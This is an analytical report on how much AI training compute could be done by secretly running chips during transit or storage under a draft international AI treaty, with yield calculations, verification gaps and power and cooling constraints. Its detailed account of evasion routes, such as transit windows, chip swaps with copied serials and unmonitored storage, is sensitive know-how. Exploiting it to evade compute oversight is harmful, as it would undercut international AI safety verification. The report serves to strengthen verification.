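# How much AI computation could be done by secretly running chips in transit or storage

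## Why chips in transit or storage could be used in secret

Researchers have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would keep AI chips, the processors that developers use to build and run AI systems, in facilities open to inspectors. Chips have to travel to those facilities, and some spend time in warehouses. During that time, whoever holds them could set them up somewhere else, run them, repack them and deliver them all. The more computing a holder could do this way, the better the evidence must be that chips in transit or storage stayed off. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that amount, but chip specifications, treaty drafts and studies of AI training supply most of the numbers needed to make one.

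### What the chips do, and why agreements count operations

An AI chip, or accelerator, is very fast at a narrow kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which can do 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. An H100-equivalent is any hardware that matches the speed of one H100.

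Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, a program feeds data to a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Further training of an already trained model is called post-training. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months, while inference continues as long as anyone uses the model.

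Treaty drafters would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Total FLOP is fairly easy to define and measure, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also treats large training runs as a rough proxy for danger. Limits would be enforced through chips because computing hardware is the only main input to AI that is a physical asset. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that this makes it easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

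### The rules in one draft agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires parties to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities, so it is the natural test case. The draft came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checking. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

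Three of those numbers limit training. A run of more than 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, needs advance notice and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because the parameters of many powerful models are already public and the drafters want to stop anyone from heavily modifying them. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the front of the field in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Operations on numbers shorter than 16 bits count in full, so a developer cannot reduce the total by using lower precision.

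Each party must also place every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) in a facility that it has declared to the Technical Body. The drafters chose 16 partly because that many would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Each party has 120 days to do this and to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, which it then updates at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor them, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move.

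For any later move, a party must notify the Technical Body at least 14 days before the planned transfer and get its approval, and inspectors may observe the transfer. The Technical Body may also require chain-of-custody records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes these as a paper trail of who is responsible for a chip, so that the latest holder is accountable if it goes missing. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

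These rules allow a transfer even if no inspector attends it. The article requires 14 days' notice before departure but sets no limit on how long the journey may take. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a stricter arrangement, in which chips may be only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in time-limited transit between them.

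Broken, defective and surplus chips count as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could write off a chip, repair it and use it unmonitored.

### Where observation can lapse

Large numbers of new chips are always on their way to a first site. Under the draft, monitoring begins at fabrication and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until installation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If each had spent 14 days between factory and data centre, between 58,000 and 77,000 of them would have been in transit at any moment (the lower figure is 1.5 million × 14/365). A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to an interview published by Tavenner, *Should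 We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026).

Consolidation would move many chips at the start of an agreement, when the registers are newest and least reliable. The article allows 120 days for consolidation, although the draft's appendix projects about two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would accompany "all major chip transfers", but the draft doesn't define "major". Each load would be small, but a haulier or depot that collects from many owners could hold many loads at once. Scher and colleagues also say that some receiving facilities may need more capacity before they can take the chips, which would have to be stored somewhere else until then.

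Moves between declared sites happen later and can involve more chips, for instance when an owner closes a data centre. The risk of secret use during these moves depends on whether inspectors choose to observe them.

On paper, the draft covers chips in storage better than chips in transit. Read literally, it counts chips in one building together, so a warehouse with more than 16 H100s is itself a cluster that the owner must declare and inspectors must monitor. In practice, this protection is only as good as the equipment that inspectors install there. Baker explicitly discusses the risk that stored chips could be used in secret, and proposes inspections to confirm that storage sites are not working as data centres.

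Chips awaiting destruction are a particular concern because many would still run and nobody expects any more work from them. One safeguard Baker mentions is a mandatory storage period before destruction, so that chips are obsolete or unusable by the time anyone could divert them. This helps against theft, but it also gives a dishonest custodian more time to use the chips unless someone monitors the storage site.

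### Running the chips and giving them back

Unobserved operation means running chips without the verifier's knowledge and then delivering them, so that none is missing when they are counted. The verifier is whoever checks compliance, the diverting host is the party that holds the chips and runs them in secret, and the window is the time the chips spend unmonitored. For example, 10,000 H100s might leave one declared facility and reach another 14 days later, with no inspector or camera watching them in between. That is about one in 2,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, a total Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI. If all 10,000 arrive, the register will show none missing, even if the diverting host ran them during the window.

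If the host keeps the chips permanently, random sampling quickly reveals that some are missing. In the check that Baker describes, inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 500 of the 10,000 had disappeared, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^100). But if the host used the chips in secret and then returned all 10,000, inspectors could examine every serial number and find nothing wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to the accounting of nuclear material. The comparison is a good one for theft but not for secret use, because uranium that has gone into a bomb is missing from the store, while an H100 that has computed for two weeks can be put back and counted.

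Smuggling is usually a form of permanent diversion in which the chips also cross a border illegally. Tavenner reports one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Unobserved operation doesn't require moving chips across a border or selling them. It also differs from misuse inside a monitored facility, such as an unapproved training run, because the draft puts power meters, cameras and inspectors in those facilities.

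Published classifications of cheating have no obvious category for the secret use of chips in transit or storage. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitored facilities that break the rules, new chips that never enter such a facility, and hidden stocks of existing chips. They count monitoring of new chips as successful if all of them enter monitored facilities, so chips that arrive after two weeks of secret use would pass. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared use of known data centres from hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips. A temporary site would be a hidden data centre while it lasted, but their study concerns thousands of chips in use for several months, longer than most deliveries should take.

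Installers often run new servers at full load for about a day to expose early failures, which is called a burn-in test. If a freight contractor does this at a depot and tells nobody, it counts as unobserved operation, because the chips ran without the verifier's knowledge and all of them arrived. It counts even though the test produced no model. This seems right, since heavy computing draws power and gives off heat whatever its purpose, so physical evidence may not distinguish a test from a training run. The contractor can avoid the problem by declaring the test beforehand.

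A server on standby draws some power, but its AI chips do almost no arithmetic, so it falls outside the definition. An agreement might still prohibit standby, because it is easier to verify that a server is off than that it is on but idle. The draft already requires owners to switch off hardware whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify, and requires inspectors or approved devices to continually confirm that it is not running. But that provision is in the article on declared facilities, and the transfer rules have no equivalent.

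The hardest case is a swap, in which the host keeps the 10,000 original chips and delivers 10,000 others of the same model. The count is still correct, so only an identity check can reveal that the registered chips have been permanently diverted. Labels are weak evidence of identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, which alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. The paper advises inspectors to check that equipment works and, as a stronger test, to have a powered-on chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key. A swap would also undermine any later proof that the chips had stayed off, because the proof would cover the substitutes while the originals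 ran elsewhere.

A host that can run the chips would get far more computing by keeping them, but it has several reasons to return them. A shipment that fails to arrive raises the alarm on a known date and casts suspicion on its last holder. A state caught keeping chips could lose more than those chips. Under the draft agreement, coalition members would by default refuse to sell chips to states outside it, and they could also impose sanctions or disrupt the offender's AI work. Kept chips must stay hidden for as long as they run, whereas a site that closes after two weeks gives analysts little time to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is about the size of the example. The host may also be a haulier or a warehouse company with a contract to deliver. Finally, a host that returns everything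 on time may be able to run chips secretly again during the next transfer.

These reasons matter less when the host has more to gain. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a few more months of computing might keep the chips and accept being discovered. Secret use suits a host that wants to remain in good standing and can finish its project in days or weeks.

### What is visible during shipping today

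Current tracking methods grew out of export controls, the American rules meant to keep advanced chips from China and certain other countries, and are designed to show where a chip is. For goods in transit, the main source of this information is paperwork, which includes bills of lading, air waybills, carriers' tracking data, and warehouses' receiving reports and inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge documents. They also say it is unclear how systematically the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, reviews the documents. Even accurate paperwork can show that a shipment spent two weeks in a warehouse without showing what happened to it there.

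In June 2025, the US had no general requirement to announce chip movements. That month, CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, recommended that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled chips. The draft agreement goes much further, requiring 14 days' notice of moves, including domestic ones.

The most promising electronic method of checking a chip's location works only after delivery. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies using its cryptographic key, and the delay puts a limit on how far away the chip can be. Developers have a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore conclude that the method would not detect diversion in transit. It would not detect use in transit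 either, because verifiers expect no reply from a chip that is being shipped, and a missing reply doesn't show that the chip is idle.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, judged five groups of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The groups were physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that only physical inspections and the signal-delay method met all four criteria. A physical inspection can take place in a warehouse, but it shows where a chip is on the day of the visit, not whether the chip was running the week before.

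Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China, a story also discussed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal that a shipment has been diverted, but it is much less useful for detecting chips being run at a depot where they were supposed to be.

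Scher and Thiergart worry that routine inspections might be too infrequent to detect chips "being moved and used". They propose continuous monitoring of declared data centres, with cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter. This would stop secret removals but would not cover chips on an approved journey. Chip companies have monitored whole journeys before. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how they used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. Baker proposes video surveillance throughout transit, which could give a verifier much the same view without an escort on every lorry.

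## From chips and days to total operations

A diverting host's yield, the total number of operations it gets from a window, is the product of four quantities:

yield = number of chips × usable seconds × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilization

Usable seconds are the part of the window in which the chips compute, so they exclude the time the host spends installing and repacking the chips. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specification. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. It stays below 100 per cent because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

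*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), distinguishes hardware-based estimates of training computation from parameter-based ones, which use the size of the model and the amount of training data. The yield formula is hardware-based, which suits hidden use because a verifier would know how many chips were away and for how long, but nothing about the model.

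### The chip-day

The formula is easier to apply with a fixed unit, the chip-day, which is one H100-equivalent running for 24 hours. The number of operations in a chip-day depends on which peak speed is used. Nvidia's datasheet (2024) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote, these speeds include sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the chip is half as fast without it. Sparsity requires a table of numbers in which half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern, and ordinary training doesn't produce such tables. The relevant speeds are therefore the "dense" ones, 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

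Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". On those assumptions:

- 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 = 989.5 trillion FLOP/s sustained
- 989.5 trillion FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.55 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day

(The sustained speed matches the H100's 16-bit peak only because the doubling for 8-bit numbers and the halving for utilization cancel out.)

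At 8.55 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, reaching the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes about 117 chip-days. Chip-days rise in proportion to FLOP, so the post-training limit of 10^23 takes 1,170, the Strict Threshold of 10^24 takes 11,700, 10^25 takes 117,000 and 10^26 takes 1.17 million. The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds are not in the draft agreement but appear in existing law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed by default to have "high-impact capabilities", as Erben and colleagues explain, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model.

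### How long each threshold takes

In theory, 100 chips running for one day perform as many operations as one chip running for 100 days. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would need to reach the Monitored and Strict Thresholds. The table shows their results in rounded units and includes a column for 10^23 FLOP at the same speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Projected registration |
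|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

The last column shows how long after the agreement takes effect the drafters expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size. For clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips, these periods are close to the time a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drafters put the largest clusters first partly because those could pass the thresholds soonest. If they applied the same reasoning to transfers, a load of 1,000 H100s could go unmonitored for about 11 days and a load of 10,000 for little more than one day. The draft contains no such limit. A workable limit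 could be longer, since nobody could start running the chips the moment they left a site, but it would still have to be shorter for larger loads.

It takes nine H100s to reach 10^22 FLOP in 14 days, 84 to reach 10^23 and 836 to reach 10^24. Shipping adds little to the risk at 10^22 FLOP, because an owner may keep 16 chips outside monitored facilities anyway, and the drafters accept that someone could reach the Monitored Threshold with undeclared chips. It adds much more at 10^24 FLOP, which a mid-sized shipment could reach in 14 days but 16 chips could not.

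### Ten thousand H100s for 14 days

If 10,000 H100s are out of sight for 14 days, that is 140,000 chip-days. At 8.55 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, they could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 12 times the Strict Threshold and about four times the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. The chips would pass 10^24 FLOP after 28 hours and 10^25 on the twelfth day.

This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that the chips compute the entire time, with power, servers and a fast network already in place. At 30 per cent utilization, the yield drops to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 10 per cent to 2.4 × 10^24. Utilization would have to fall to about 4 per cent before the yield dropped below the Strict Threshold.

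Several assumptions could also be unfavourable at once. If the host uses 16-bit numbers, achieves 30 per cent utilization and loses four of the 14 days to installation and repacking, the total is 10,000 × 864,000 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a fifth of the ceiling but still more than twice the Strict Threshold, so errors in utilization or number format are unlikely to bring this example under the threshold. The total would fall below the threshold if the host could power and connect only a few hundred of the chips.

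### Number formats

A 16-bit number takes up twice as much space as an 8-bit one and records a value more precisely. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Training a given model on given data takes roughly the same number of additions and multiplications in either format, so the main benefit of shorter numbers is that training finishes sooner.

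The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts a training run's operations in two ways and uses the higher result. One count is the number of operations the chips perform in whatever format they use, and the other is the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. The draft doesn't specify the conversion. If two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations is equivalent to 5 × 10^23 16-bit operations, so it counts as 10^24. If the draft used only the 16-bit equivalent, a developer could double the permitted number of operations by switching to 8 bits, or quadruple it by switching to 4.

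The rule may overstate how much useful training chips can do at low precision. Four-bit arithmetic rounds heavily, so 10^24 operations at 4 bits may train a worse model than 10^24 at 16 bits. The 4-bit totals are therefore best treated as upper limits on useful training, but they still matter because Nvidia now advertises a 4-bit speed specifically for training.

### Newer chips

The H100 is convenient for comparison, but the largest new data centres now mostly use other chips. Nvidia sells much of its hardware as racks, which are cabinets of 72 interconnected chips. The table gives the dense speed per chip, calculated by dividing Nvidia's rack specifications by 72, and the number of 8-bit operations that 10,000 chips would perform in 14 days at 50 per cent utilization.

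| Chip (rack) | 16-bit, trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit | 4-bit | Yield of 10,000 chips in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none listed | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 NVL72) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Nvidia lists a single GB200 rack at 720 quadrillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so its dense speed is half that, or 360 quadrillion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, gives a dense speed of 5 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, which comes to the same total for the rack's 72 chips. At 50 per cent utilization, the rack sustains 180 quadrillion (1.8 × 10^17) FLOP/s and reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 15.4 hours. In 14 days it could reach 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the post-training limit.

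The GB300, the next generation, is no faster than the GB200 at 16 or 8 bits, but Nvidia lists it as 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. Vera Rubin is a much larger step. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped, and Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). AMD's competing Helios racks were in full production by July (The Straits Times, 2026, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*).

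Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin rack at 1,260 quadrillion FLOP/s for 8-bit training. This figure is dense, but the 720 published for the GB200 rack is not, so the two can't be compared directly. On a dense basis, the new rack is three and a half times as fast. At 50 per cent utilization it reaches 10^22 FLOP in 4.4 hours and 7.6 × 10^23 in 14 days. With 4-bit numbers it could reach 1.5 × 10^24 in 14 days, so on paper one rack could exceed the Strict Threshold in that time.

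Sixteen of these racks have about the same 8-bit speed as 10,000 H100s, which would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Larger deliveries are coming. Nvidia is working with a Japanese company, Noetra, on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips. The chips would probably arrive in batches, but if all of them were out of sight at once, they could perform up to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a day, more than 10,000 H100s could in 14 days.

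Faster chips also expose a gap in the draft agreement's unit of measurement. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of its numbers. The two definitions agree for the H100, because 989 × 16 = 15,824, and for Blackwell, which is about 2.5 H100-equivalents under either definition.

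The two definitions of an H100-equivalent give different values for Rubin. Its 16-bit speed makes it worth 4 H100-equivalents, but its 8-bit TPP of 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 makes it worth 8.8, because Nvidia increased speed at low precision much more than at 16 bits. Exceeding the 16-H100 limit above which a cluster needs monitoring therefore takes four Rubin chips under the first definition and two under the second.

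The choice also affects any estimate of yield. A register that used 16-bit speed would record a Vera Rubin rack as 291 H100-equivalents, and the chip-day rule would then give 9.6 hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, when the correct figure at 8 bits is 4.4 hours. A verifier should either use the actual chip's 8-bit speed or convert with the highest TPP the chip achieves in any format. The draft gives the formula for TPP but doesn't specify which format to use. An annex could easily fix this.

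### How long chips stay out of sight

The remaining quantity in the formula is time. Journey times depend on the route, the carrier and customs, so the table assumes three days for a delivery by air or road and 30 days for one by sea. A week-long customs hold would add 6 × 10^24 FLOP to either. Two of the longer periods in the table come from the draft agreement. All the yields are upper limits for 10,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilization.

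| Window | Basis | Chip-days | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Assumed delivery by air or road | 30,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 14 days | Example above | 140,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | Assumed delivery by sea | 300,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | Longest gap between register updates | 900,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 120 days | Time allowed for consolidation | 1.2 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | Assumed storage before destruction | 3.65 million | 3.1 × 10^26 |

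The 14 days in the example are also an assumption, and match the draft's notice period for transfers only by coincidence.

Storage accounts for most of the possible computation because it can last much longer than a journey. If a batch spends three days on the road and 90 in a warehouse, 97 per cent of the possible computation could happen in the warehouse. Stored chips may also have no delivery date, whereas someone is expecting a shipment. The draft sets no deadline for destroying surplus chips, so some could stay in storage for a long time. A thousand surplus H100s held for a year represent 365,000 chip-days, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is two and a half times the total for the 14-day example, with a tenth of its 10,000 chips. A hundred H100s in a storeroom could reach the Strict Threshold in 117 days.

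A long stay also helps the host because installation and repacking take up a smaller share of the time.

However, a warehouse stays in one place, so inspectors can watch it more easily than a lorry or a ship. Since the draft requires monitoring of stores this size, these large yields are possible only where monitoring has failed or hasn't yet begun, which is most likely during the 120-day consolidation period. Ten thousand H100s in a depot left unmonitored for that whole period could, in theory, reach 10^26 FLOP three days before it ended.

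One training run could be spread over several short journeys and several batches of chips, because developers routinely save a partly trained model and resume later. If 1.5 million H100s a year each spent 14 days between factory and data centre, the total would be 21 million chip-days in transit a year. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 11,700 chip-days, or about one in 1,800 of that total. A verifier that set a limit for each shipment separately could therefore approve every shipment and still miss a prohibited run.

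## Power, cooling, servers and set-up time

The ceiling of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is based on chips that already have electricity, cooling and working servers. Crated chips have none of these, so the diverting host has to supply them, and a shortage of any one limits the yield. Electricity is likely to matter most, because a host with money can hire installers and fans within days, while a supply of several megawatts usually takes much longer to arrange.

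### Power and energy

An H100 at full load uses about 700 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a mean peak of 696 W in a stress test and 72.5 W at idle. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for the DGX H100, the company's eight-chip server, which is 1.275 kW per chip including the processors, memory, network cards and fans. At about 1.3 kW each, the 10,000 H100s in the example need 13 megawatts (MW). Switches and storage add to this. In Nvidia's design for a 1,016-chip system, the servers account for 90 per cent of the power, so the whole system uses about 1.4 kW per chip, excluding the cooling plant.

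In practice, servers seem to use less than their rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data, and found that even demanding training workloads drew on average no more than 76 per cent of the rated 10.2 kW, or about 0.97 kW per chip. Nvidia's guide, however, says that the servers run at or near their peak continuously. The measurements are better evidence of how much energy a run would use, but an electrician would still plan for the rating. The difference is modest, since a given supply could run a third more chips at 0.97 kW each than at 1.3 kW.

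Power per chip leads directly to the energy cost of computation. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilization:

- 989.5 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour
- 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP ÷ 1.3 kWh = 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour

Reaching the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP therefore takes about 3.6 megawatt-hours (MWh), the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP takes 36 MWh, and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes 365 MWh. These amounts don't depend on how many chips the host runs or for how long, so energy is a convenient way to check any claim about hidden computing.

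A host without a large grid connection could use generators. If a big diesel generator produces between 3.5 and 4 kWh per litre, 10^24 FLOP would take very roughly 100,000 litres of fuel, or about three road tankers. Running all 10,000 chips for 14 days would take 4,370 MWh, which requires 1.2 million litres, or two or three tankers a day. That many deliveries would probably attract attention, even if a few generators behind a building did not.

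Newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia (2025) says that eight GB200 racks, which hold 576 Blackwell chips in total, need 1.2 MW. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100 MW data centre.

| Chip | Power per chip | FLOP per kWh | Energy for 10^24 FLOP | Diesel for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 kW | 2.7 × 10^18 | 365 MWh | 100,000 litres |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.1 kW | 4.3 × 10^18 | 231 MWh | 63,000 litres |
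| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 1.3 × 10^19 | 79 MWh | 22,000 litres |

Rubin chips use less than a quarter as much energy as H100s for the same number of 8-bit operations, so a limit on power that holds for H100s may not hold for the chips manufacturers are now shipping.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which an H100 server removes by blowing air. Nvidia recommends at least 4.4 cubic metres of air per minute for each kilowatt. One server needs 45 cubic metres a minute, 1 MW of servers needs 4,400, and the full 13 MW needs 58,000.

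Suppose a host ran 1 MW of servers in a warehouse with a floor of 1,000 square metres and a 10-metre ceiling. The fans would have to replace all the air in the building about every two and a quarter minutes. With the doors shut and no ventilation, the air would warm by 1 °C roughly every 12 seconds, ignoring the heat absorbed by the walls and floor. The DGX H100's maximum operating temperature is 30 °C, so a warehouse that started at 20 °C would be too hot for it after about two minutes.

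Open doors and industrial fans might be enough in cool weather. Nvidia specifies filtered air, but a host that needed the servers for only a week or two might accept some dust. Nvidia normally puts four of these servers in a rack, drawing a total of 40.8 kW, but suggests spreading them out where cooling is weak, and a warehouse has plenty of floor space for that. Air cooling at around 1 MW would be inconvenient, but a competent host could probably manage it, while 13 MW would require a purpose-built cooling plant.

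Air-cooled servers may still need chilled water from the building. The H100 server tested in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) was in a rack with a heat exchanger in its rear door, fed with water at 15.5 °C. Even large companies find cooling hard to change at short notice. Meta explains in *Training large language models at scale* (2024) that it kept its H100s air-cooled because it had no time to change the cooling infrastructure, and redesigned the servers' mechanical and thermal parts instead.

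Newer racks need liquid cooling, so they can't run without pipes, pumps and somewhere to reject the heat, however well ventilated the building is. In a GB200 rack, liquid cools the main chips and processors while air cools everything else, so the building has to provide both. Vera Rubin compute trays are entirely liquid-cooled, according to Nvidia. Once the plumbing is in place, Rubin is easier to cool than its power suggests, because Nvidia lists an inlet temperature of 45 °C, which outdoor radiators should be able to maintain in most climates without refrigeration.

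### What arrives in the crates

Chips travel in several forms, and the form determines how much other equipment the host must have ready.

Server makers can buy H100s on a baseboard that holds eight of them. According to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, the board weighs 24 kg and typically uses 5.6 kW. It includes the chips' own memory and the fast links between them, but a working server also needs general-purpose processors, main memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and fans. To use the whole example shipment in this form, a host would need 1,250 matching servers without the boards. Shipping chips separately from their servers is therefore a possible safeguard, but it would be a weak one against a host that had stocked up on servers beforehand. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, clusters are selected for monitoring by counting AI chips and those chips' memory,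 so a building full of servers without AI chips wouldn't qualify.

A complete server removes most of these difficulties. The DGX H100 comes with 2 terabytes of memory, network cards and six 3.3 kW power supplies. Each server travels on its own pallet, with a total weight of 191 kg, so 10,000 chips would arrive as 1,250 pallets weighing about 240 tonnes. The host still has to provide cooling and, according to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, power at 200 to 240 volts. A job that fits on one server's eight chips needs little more, but for a job that spans many servers, the host must also supply switches and cables. Nvidia's 1,016-chip design uses 48 switches to connect the servers and 16 more for storage, and it limits InfiniBand cables, which link the servers, to 50 metres.

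An integrated rack such as the GB200 NVL72 arrives with its 72 chips, internal switches and power shelves already connected. Each of its 18 compute trays has about 15 terabytes of local storage, so a single rack could do useful work without a separate storage system. Dell assembles and tests GB300 racks before shipping them to data centres, so that they can be set up quickly. The difficulty is finding a suitable building. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives the GB200 rack's weight as 1.36 tonnes and its power as 120 kW, while many data centres can supply no more than 60 kW to a rack. A host with a suitable site could probably start an integrated rack sooner than nine separate H100 servers, but a host with only an ordinary warehouse would have nowhere to connect the rack.

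### Installation and testing

Legitimate builders also want to work fast, so their build times give some idea of what a secret host could manage. The best-known quick build is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. Nvidia (2024) reported that the site and its 100,000 chips took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. A host that needed 19 days would miss a 14-day window. But a host with 10,000 chips would have only a tenth as many to install, and Nvidia doesn't say how many of the 100,000 were working by day 19. A host without a site would also need a building and a power supply, which presumably took up much of the 122 days.

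Nvidia advertises that its standard GB200 system cuts deployment for ordinary customers "from months to weeks". A host with a 14-day window would have to deploy faster than this and then take everything apart again.

The physical work grows with the number of servers. If a small team with a lift takes an hour to unpack, mount and connect one server, all 1,250 take 1,250 team-hours. Finishing in two days would require 26 teams working around the clock. Two teams working at the same pace could set up 96 servers in that time, which is about what 1 MW can run.

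Getting the machines to work together can take longer than installing them. When Imbue, an American AI company, set up a training cluster from bare machines, it had more than 12,000 network connections to check, and one unreliable link could slow the entire run. Trials on a few machines can also miss problems. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a South Korean cluster of 504 Blackwell chips in 2025. Tests with two to four servers had not revealed a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60. Processing speed also fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (pieces of text) per second when the engineers went from 16 servers to 60, until they changed how the work was divided. At one stage, the job took more than eight hours to start because of a data-loading fault.

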